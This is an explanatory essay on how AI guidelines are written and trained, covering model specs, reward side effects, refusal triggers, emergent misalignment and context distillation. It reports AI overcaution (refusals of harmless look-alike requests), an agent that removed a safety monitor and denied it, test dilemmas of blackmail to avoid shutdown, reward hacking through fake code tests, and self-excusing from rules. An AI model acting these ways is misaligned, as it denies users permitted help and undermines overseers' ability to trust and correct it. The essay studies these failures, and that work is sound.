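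OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says one aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

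Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its hierarchy, was fundamentally unchanged, but that the discussion of letter and spirit was longer. In that discussion, OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", and also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can, and otherwise check which one is meant. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and its own, including those in the Spec.

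It is harder for a model to check what a developer meant by an instruction than what a user meant, because the developer isn't part of the conversation. The user can't speak for the developer and may never have seen the rule. For most badly scoped developer instructions, the model therefore has to infer the intent from the prompt and from its general knowledge of why businesses write such rules.

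In an example from the 2025 edition, a developer tells the model that it is an agent for a recipe app that provides recipes and culinary advice. A user then asks for the latest sports news. The prompt doesn't forbid this, so on a literal reading the model could answer. In OpenAI's preferred response, the model politely declines and offers help with cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instruction.

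Here, reading for purpose makes the rule broader, but with another request it would make the rule narrower. A user who has just grabbed a hot pan and asks how to treat the burn isn't asking for a recipe or culinary advice, so a model that had learned from the sports example to refuse anything off-topic would refuse to help. No developer of a cooking app would want that, and a model that follows the rule's purpose would tell the user to cool the burn under running water. The results differ because the developer probably limited the app to food to keep it focused, which is a reason to refuse a sports bulletin but hardly matters when someone is hurt.

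Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new edition is that several considerations already determine the answers to many of its new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The sports request has a similar weakness as a guide to scope, because it is so far from cooking that a model could get it right with a crude test of subject matter.

### A French message to an English-only assistant

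Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to consider what an operator (a business that builds on Claude) would most plausibly want in a situation the operator didn't foresee when writing its instruction. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, but both give a model much the same task in this case.

Suppose an operator's prompt includes "Answer only in formal English", and a user writes in French. The user hasn't asked for a reply in French, so there may be no conflict between instructions. A system that checked only for conflicts would then follow the rule and reply in English to someone who might not be able to read it.

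The operator may have wanted formality, and written "English" only because every customer so far had used it. Or the operator may have wanted English itself, because the staff who review the conversations read nothing else. The rest of the prompt may show which. If it describes an English school whose students are supposed to practise, Claude should reply in English, possibly in simple words. If it describes a hotel that welcomes guests from France and includes a request for a polite tone throughout, formal French is the better guess.

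If the prompt doesn't show which reading the operator meant, Claude could reply formally in both languages, so that both a French speaker and the operator's staff can read the answer. The reply is twice as long, and it violates the word "only", so an automatic checker of the kind used in hierarchy benchmarks would probably mark it wrong. It would also be a poor choice if software expected a reply of a fixed length. Still, an operator who meant either reading would not object much, so replying in both languages is safer than guessing. OpenAI's advice to cover the possible readings leads to the same reply.

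Claude can reach this answer without letting the user decide how to read the operator's rule. The French message is evidence of a situation that the operator may not have foreseen. A user who wrote in English, "Your language rule doesn't apply to me", would be making an argument with much less evidence behind it. With this distinction, a model can notice a badly scoped rule and still resist being talked out of a good one. The distinction is less useful when only the user knows the relevant fact, as with the shop's customer.

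### Purpose as an excuse

Reading rules by their purpose gives a model a way to justify disobedience. Almost any rule fails to serve its purpose in some case, and a capable model can probably argue that the present case is one of them when a rule gets in its way. Schauer's warning about people who may set rules aside applies to models too, and the risk grows when a model acts on its own. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an incident, disclosed by OpenAI a week before the new Spec appeared, in which an agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The account does not suggest that the agent had reasoned about the monitor's purpose, but it shows the kind of safeguard that could be lost if agents can excuse themselves from rules.

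The usual response is to separate firm limits from ordinary instructions. Constantin reports that most rules in the new Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In the 2025 edition, these limits are "root" rules, which come only from the Spec and its detailed policies. They are mostly prohibitions, and no message in a conversation can override them. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. A model with this structure can guess which language a hotel wants its replies in, because a wrong guess does little harm, but it shouldn't use the same freedom on a rule about weapons.

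OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that the company doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously or to choose which instructions to obey by their view of what is good for society. A model that interprets a rule by its purpose should therefore infer what the developer wanted, which is a narrower question than what would be best. People can check the model's answer afterwards by showing the developer the response. If the model states its assumption openly ("I've replied in French because you wrote in French") instead of silently reinterpreting the rule, the developer can find and correct a bad guess.

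The separation works well at the extremes but less well in between, where some ordinary instructions matter a great deal. "Never refund more than $100 without a manager's approval" isn't a root rule, but a model that guesses wrongly about its purpose can lose a business a lot of money. For such rules, the harm an error could do is a better guide than the rule's rank. A reasonable guess about purpose may be enough when the model can easily undo the action, but if the wording forbids something irreversible, the model should wait for someone with the authority to approve it. The Spec's principle on controlling side effects supports this caution, but Mowshowitz notes, with regret, that OpenAI moved it in October from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

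Firm limits need interpretation as well. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition puts more emphasis on using root rules to prevent models from exposing private information or breaking applicable laws. It can be hard to tell whether a particular answer does either, so a model can misread these rules even though users and developers can't override them.

A firm limit can also cover cases it should not, and then nobody in the conversation can correct it. That risk is worth accepting for a few narrow rules against grave harm, but not for an instruction about diversity in pictures or edits to files. This is one reason why the capitalised "MUST" in Claude Code's malware reminder did so much damage. If a company writes every instruction as though it were a firm limit, its model has no way to distinguish the ones that should allow exceptions.

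Sticking to the letter of the rules isn't safe in the long run either. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thought an earlier edition's references to the spirit of the rules made a lot of sense, and argued that a purely rule-based approach "seems doomed as capabilities advance sufficiently". More capable agents meet more situations that no author foresaw, and they can do more damage by following a rule that doesn't fit. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring training methods to teach them the values behind its rules.

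## Guidelines trained into the model

A model trained on a guideline learns whatever the training examples or rewards favoured, which may not match the rule the company wrote down. Nobody can read its weights to see which requests the guideline covers, and the company can't remove the guideline by deleting a line of text.

### Three ways to teach a rule

Suppose a company wants its model to recommend a doctor whenever a user describes a serious symptom. It can collect a few thousand conversations in which an assistant does so, and fine-tune the model to make those answers more likely. The training data may never include the rule itself. For each request x and example answer y, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y in response to x.

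In reinforcement learning, the company instead scores the model's own answers and trains it towards the ones that score well. If long answers also happen to score higher, the model will learn to write at length as well as to recommend doctors.

The company can also train the model on documents that state the rule and explain it, much as the model originally learned from web pages. Anthropic generates articles and stories based on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says plays "a crucial role in our training process". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents taught Claude the constitution's contents better than conversations with the same information did.

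Example answers, like written rules, can leave out the conditions under which a behaviour is appropriate. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that training data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely shows all the limits on when. Companies assemble this data from many separate sets, each meant to teach one thing, and a model can learn to associate that thing with an incidental feature of the set. If the requests in a coding set use unusually formal vocabulary, the model may treat formal vocabulary as a sign that the user wants code.

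When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of plans for different weather by writing a computer program, apparently because the list repeated the word "if". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary website function, saying that the request, which mentioned invoices and vouchers, was dangerous. In other conversations, a company would want its model to correct errors, write code and refuse to help with fraud.

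Murray and colleagues found these cases with a program that searches for failures and recombines the features of the worst ones, so the cases don't show how often ordinary users get such answers. But the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. When the researchers reworded each request 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of the answers. The researchers then traced many failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular patterns in that data.

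### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

OpenAI's models learned a far odder habit from a reward. They began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Most of the uses were in metaphors, and the company wasn't especially alarmed.

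Mentions of creatures jumped again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. In the Nerdy system prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

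A playful prompt could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher, though that figure doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI wanted playfulness, but the model received only the scores, and mentioning a goblin tended to raise them.

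OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The rates themselves could still differ. If they doubled from 2% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it, most of the mentions would still be in Nerdy conversations. But ChatGPT handles so many conversations that even a small rate outside Nerdy would produce a lot of mentions.

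Supervised fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because companies often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so some of the examples did too. Fine-tuning on those examples made the model more likely to mention goblins, and its next batch of answers contained more of them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

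OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt under which the model learned it. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from reused answers.

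To stop the loop, the company removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. A tendency to write about goblins might survive that filter, although nobody appears to have tested this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model, one that gives malicious or deceptive answers, wrote sequences of numbers. Even after researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

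### Patching a trained habit with a prompt

The changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI relied on the line it had added to the Codex prompt telling the model not to talk about goblins and similar creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Some people use Codex to write fantasy games, and a flat ban would misfire if they asked it to fix a goblin's walking animation.

The line in Codex's instructions that restricts mentions of goblins and other creatures doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit remains in any product that uses the model without such a line. A list of creatures also won't stop a tic that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI's command for running Codex without the restriction deletes every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins", so anyone can test the effect of removing it. The company hasn't published figures on how well the line works.

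Other experiments suggest that a prompt can weaken a trained habit without eliminating it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests. With no system prompt, it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut the acceptance rate to 26.2%. The original model accepted none, with or without that prompt.

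In another experiment, the same kind of model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming problems, because the grader accepted a fake test that the model had written. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. The goblin line probably works better, since a model can easily detect whether it is about to write "goblin". Still, a company that relies on a prompt to correct its training should measure the result.

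### Why some habits stay with their prompt

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know why some habits spread beyond the prompt in which a model learns them, and goblins were one of their test cases. They fine-tuned two small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", placing the same system prompt before every example. They repeated this with 15 different prompts and three other behaviours (short reasoning, flattery and cheating on code), which gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated

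narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The second rate left out prompts that explicitly asked for the behaviour. A model that mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in 10% under other prompts would have a narrowness of 50 percentage points.

The researchers explain the spread by how close the prompted character is to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. If a training prompt brings out a character close to the default, fine-tuning changes something that every conversation shares, so the habit spreads. A habit trained into a very different character mostly stays with that character. To measure closeness, the researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt, averaged its internal state at the last token, and compared that average with the default's.

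Habits were narrower, meaning more confined to the prompt used in training, when that prompt was further from the default before training. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points.

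OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, so this evidence suggests that the habit of mentioning goblins should have spread less than it did. Earlier training may explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it flattery under other prompts, the narrowness of the flattery fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, and if the company reused goblin answers without the Nerdy prompt, it was teaching the habit directly to the default assistant. OpenAI didn't specify in its post which prompts accompanied those examples.

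### Harmless words that come to cause refusals

The goblins spread from one prompt to others, but a trained guideline can also misfire on requests made under the same prompt. Safety training is the most common example. A company trains its model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The request is harmful because of the deception, but it also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Since the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may learn to associate those phrases with refusing. The researchers call such harmless features refusal triggers.

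To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request with only the harm removed. A request for how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally and securely. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which its makers had altered to refuse very little, turned down 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it predictably turned down all of them, since the training included no requests that it should answer. It still refused 71.4% when general requests with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight in training.

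Refusals became less frequent as the wording moved away from the original. For a vague version about obtaining documents safely from an office, the refusal rate was 45.4% when general examples were included. The general examples helped less with close matches, probably because those examples had little in common with the harmful requests.

Xue and colleagues therefore used the cleaned requests themselves as examples that the model should answer. The table compares 248 of these with about 22,000 general examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

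| Requests given to the Llama model | Refused before safety training | Refused after training with general examples | Refused after training with cleaned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |

The cleaned requests greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model still refused harmless requests more often than it originally had, and it answered more harmful ones. The measure of discriminability used earlier for system prompts, d', rose only from 2.0 to 2.2 between harmful and everyday requests. Much of the improvement on everyday requests therefore came from a general drop in readiness to refuse. Between harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, d' rose from −0.8 to 1.2, so the model had become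 much better at the distinction its training examples illustrated.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why the two kinds of refusal tend to rise together. When training makes a model likelier to refuse a harmful request x, its chance of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when training on the two requests would push the model's weights in similar directions. "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" and "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" mean very different things, but K was large for such pairs in the models studied. It stayed large throughout safety training, so what the models learned about the harmful request carried over to the harmless one.

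The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but also more than 20% of harmless look-alikes. The smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training. Lu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding an earlier stage that separates the model's internal representations of harmful requests from those of look-alikes. Their method and the cleaned requests both give the model information about where the guideline should stop applying, which refusals alone don't contain.

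### Teaching reasons along with answers

A company can't write a contrasting example for every possible request, so it would help if a model could learn a guideline's purpose and work out the boundary itself. Kutasov and colleagues tested something close to this on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas.

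Anthropic first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which told the model to weigh its obligations openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training the model on the examples. The choices in the two sets were equally good, but the new answers explained the ethics behind them, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The model learns to act as if the deleted instruction were still there, so the system prompt becomes a trained guideline.

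Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, even though the assistant in these conversations had no tools and nothing to gain. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the explanations seems to have been essential, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

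Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas. A company that relied on the test alone would have missed this misbehavior.

The original fault arose because nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the good behaviour it taught carried over poorly to an agent with access to a company's email. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations led to a small but significant improvement, even though no task required the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

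These tests concern serious misconduct, where there is little doubt about what the model should do. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still misjudge whether a guideline about showing varied people applies to a historical picture. But the experiments support the idea that models generalize better from examples that come with explanations. Authors need that because they can't foresee every request.

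Results from OpenAI are less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, and a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the wrong one. A third copy skipped this step. The three scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The first two scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversation, and all three scored about the same on agent tasks.

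The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so including reasons doesn't guarantee that training will generalise. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw an improvement with 14 million tokens of stories. The training that followed may matter more. OpenAI followed the documents with training in maths, coding and reasoning, and left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Anthropic followed its documents with ordinary chat examples and, in some experiments, further training against harmful behaviour, and the benefits lasted.

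Opinions differ within Anthropic on how broadly such methods work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out a research team's plans and isn't a controlled comparison, but it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Anthropic had been using the methods described there on every production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

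The two accounts are compatible, because including reasons can make training generalize further but still not far enough. Kutasov and colleagues also found that demonstrations without reasons generalize poorly, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Known faults may be easier to correct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

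### Narrow training with broad effects

Training sometimes changes a model's behavior much more broadly than anyone intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no explanation. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give dangerous advice and tell users that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

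Betley and colleagues also used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment didn't appear. Because the answers were identical in both sets, the model must have generalized from something else, and the researchers suggest that it was the assistant's apparent intent. Inserting a flaw seems malicious when the user doesn't know about it and helpful when the user asked for it. A company that trains a guideline through examples may likewise teach the model an unintended lesson about the assistant's character.

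Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contains, the model infers an intent or context from the data, or the effect comes from the training process itself. The first has some strong experimental support. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of directions in the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But this doesn't exclude the second, since a model might infer malicious intent from the data and then adopt the matching persona.

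The effect is also less dependable than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few examples of good behavior had seemed to remove it almost at once, but that result was mostly an effect of answer length. A narrow guideline won't necessarily corrupt a model, but companies can't rule that out by reading the training examples.

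### Controlling how far training spreads

Some guidelines are meant to apply in one setting and others in all of them. OpenAI wanted the Nerdy style to appear in only one personality, while Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse to blackmail people in every product. A trained behaviour tends to spread too far when training alters the default assistant, when the examples imply a general trait, or when no examples show where the behaviour should stop. It tends not to spread far enough when all the examples come from one setting, such as chats without tools, or when they show the right answer without the reasons for it.

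For a guideline that belongs to one prompt, Zhao and colleagues tried adding a penalty during training:

total loss = task loss + D(original model, new model)

D measures how much the two models' answers differ when there is no system prompt. The model can therefore learn the habit under the training prompt but is penalised for changing its default behaviour. With the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under others. Without it, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. A similar penalty in the programming experiment reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training.

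This penalty would probably have helped with the goblins, but it can't fix a refusal trigger. It separates one prompt from another, and a request for help with a video may come under the same prompt as a request for help with a fraud. The model needs contrasting examples to learn to tell those requests apart. The penalty would also be a mistake for a guideline that should apply everywhere, because it works by keeping the guideline out of the default assistant.

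Stopping training earlier is a simpler option. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually master the task before they become misaligned, and stopping in time avoided the problem in most cases while keeping more than 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful, because the effects of secure and insecure examples on a Qwen coding model began to diverge after about 40 training steps, while its task performance was still improving. A company may therefore have to give up some of the behaviour it wanted, and it needs to test for side effects throughout training to know when to stop. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that restricting the changes to a model's later layers also reduced the harmful spread, compared with ordinary training that taught the intended behaviour equally well.

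Some side effects may also be predictable before training starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads unevenly across test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The method needs a list of questions to check, so a company can't use it to predict side effects on a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

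## The same guideline delivered by three routes

A company can put a guideline in the system prompt, insert it during conversations or train it into the model. To find out which route causes the fewest misfires, researchers would need to deliver the same guideline by all three and count the mistakes on requests it wasn't written to cover. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. Several studies deliver the same content by different routes, but most compare only two and measure something other than misfires.

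### Guidelines in the system prompt or beside the task

*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and using other tools. The researchers' software monitors an agent's work, writes short guidelines for improving it (such as trying synonyms when a search fails) and adds them to the agent's prompt. The researchers tested four places to put these guidelines, using 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark.

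| Where the guidelines went | Tasks solved | Errors | Times an agent hit its step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no guidelines) | 32.7% | 1,714 | 255 |
| System prompt | 46.1% | 1,461 | 227 |
| User prompt | 41.2% | 1,000 | 130 |
| Lasting ones in the system prompt, task-specific ones in the user prompt | 35.8% | 1,204 | 141 |
| Saved ones in the system prompt, new ones in the user prompt | 43.6% | 1,109 | 139 |

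Agents made the fewest errors with the guidelines in the user prompt but solved more tasks with them in the system prompt. Pei and colleagues suggest that agents treat text in the user prompt as a direct order, follow it too strictly and stop too early. They call this over-compliance. If they are right, text that a product inserts alongside a user's request should be more likely to misfire than the same text in a system prompt.

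The evidence for this is thin. The agents solved 76 tasks with one placement and 68 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. They also took almost the same total number of steps (7,430 and 7,408), though we would expect fewer from a group that generally gave up early. And the guidelines weren't identical, because the software kept writing new ones as the agents worked. It made 1,648 updates with the user prompt and 1,379 with the system prompt.

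### Reading something or being trained on it

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) also compares putting information in a model's context window with fine-tuning the model on it. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways. Some described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". When asked to name the celebrity who fit a description, the model with the facts in its context was right nearly every time. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

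The gap was smaller in tests that used nonsense words, and both methods struggled with categories that the training data gave only one fact about. The researchers also had a model read the material and write down what followed from it. When they added those inferences to the training data, fine-tuning did about as well as reading, and sometimes better. The equivalent for a guideline would be to have a model work out how the rule applies to unusual requests, then train on the results. However, the study covered facts and a simple procedure, not rules of behaviour.

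Reading may not always have the advantage. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning did better on strings like those in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on other kinds of strings.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to the question of misfires. They gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, one version of the model got it from the most persuasive of 20 system prompts, and another learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true. Both versions used the false temperature in related tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven.

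When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, the prompted version often gave it up, while the trained version usually defended it unless the fact contradicted basic science or history. Without precautions, the trained model also mentioned the fact too readily when answering unrelated questions. To prevent this, the researchers put a tag before each synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

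Personalities behave much like facts in this respect. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a poetic one, either in a system prompt or by fine-tuning. They then told the models to drop any role-play. The prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character.

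These results suggest that a user can talk a model out of a guideline more easily when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training. That may be less true of current commercial models, because companies train them to rank the system prompt above the user's requests. Maiya and colleagues' models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Training also makes some guidelines work better. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) found that small models answered in a conversational tone more reliably after fine-tuning, even on only 100 examples, than with a system prompt. For complicated rules, the size of the advantage probably depends on the model. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used policies written as chains of conditions about what a picture shows. With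 the longest text-only policies in the prompt, a small Qwen model answered correctly 13% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 90% of the time, so Claude had much less to gain from training.

### Training a model to act as if the prompt were there

Context distillation is the most direct way to move an instruction from one route to another. A "teacher" model reads the instruction and a "student" model doesn't, and training makes the student's answers resemble the teacher's. For an instruction c, the student learns to minimise

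average over training requests x of D(student's answer to x, teacher's answer to c and x)

where D measures how much the two models' probabilities for each next word differ.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, using one system prompt for medical exam questions and another for recognising harmful posts. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B. In the older method, the student imitates the teacher's written answers. In the newer one, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each word.

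| How the model got the instruction | Medical questions | Harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 59.4% | 30.7% |
| System prompt | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Trained in, older method | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| Trained in, newer method | 76.3% | 83.1% |

The trained models did better than the same model reading the prompt, probably in part because their training used the same type of questions as the test. The researchers also checked how training on the harmful-posts prompt affected a small Qwen model's answers to unrelated medical questions. Accuracy stayed about the same with the newer method and ended up about four points lower with the older one. The instruction was the same in both cases, so the loss on out-of-scope requests depended on the training method.

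The average in the formula covers only the requests in the training set, which leaves a gap in context distillation. If the set includes out-of-scope requests and the teacher handles them well, the student learns when not to apply the instruction. If the teacher misapplies the instruction to them, the student learns to do the same. If the set leaves them out, training doesn't directly determine how the student will respond to them.

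Keeping an instruction in the prompt during training isn't enough to make a model follow it once the text is deleted. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried this with their picture policies, and the model did little better than chance, so it had evidently learned to rely on the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, used a similar dependence. They trained business policies into a model but gave each policy a short identifier, which the product puts in the prompt when the policy applies. A company could then stop invoking a trained policy by leaving out its identifier, although some of the policy's effects might remain.

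A prompt used during training can also change how far a habit spreads, in ways that are hard to predict. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit factual errors and testing whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. A system prompt about admitting errors made the honesty spread less, while one describing a thoroughly honest character made it spread further in two of four tasks.

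### A guideline about doctors

Suppose a company writes the guideline "Advise seeing a doctor when someone describes symptoms". Its purpose is to get ill people to medical help. Three users then make requests that the author didn't consider:

- A novelist wants a scene in which a sea captain coughs blood and hides it from the crew.
- A vet asks about a spaniel with pale gums that keeps vomiting.
- A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue samples, lists a patient's symptoms and asks which laboratory test would distinguish between two tumours.

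All three describe symptoms, so the wording covers them, but none of them needs the advice.

**In the system prompt,** the guideline probably wouldn't affect the captain, because a capable model can read the rule and the request together. The pathologist's question looks more like the cases the author had in mind, so the most likely misfire is an extra sentence advising the pathologist to see a doctor. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that cautionary prompts made models more likely to refuse without making them much better at recognising harm, which supports the general risk. It is conjecture that advice to see a doctor works the same way.

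**With request rewriting,** the novelist could get a worse result. The rewriter might change the request to "a scene in which a sea captain coughs blood and a shipmate urges the captain to see a doctor". The writing model would then produce that scene, and the captain's illness would no longer be a secret. There is good evidence for this mechanism, because image products have repeatedly added unwanted details this way, but this example of it in a writing product is invented.

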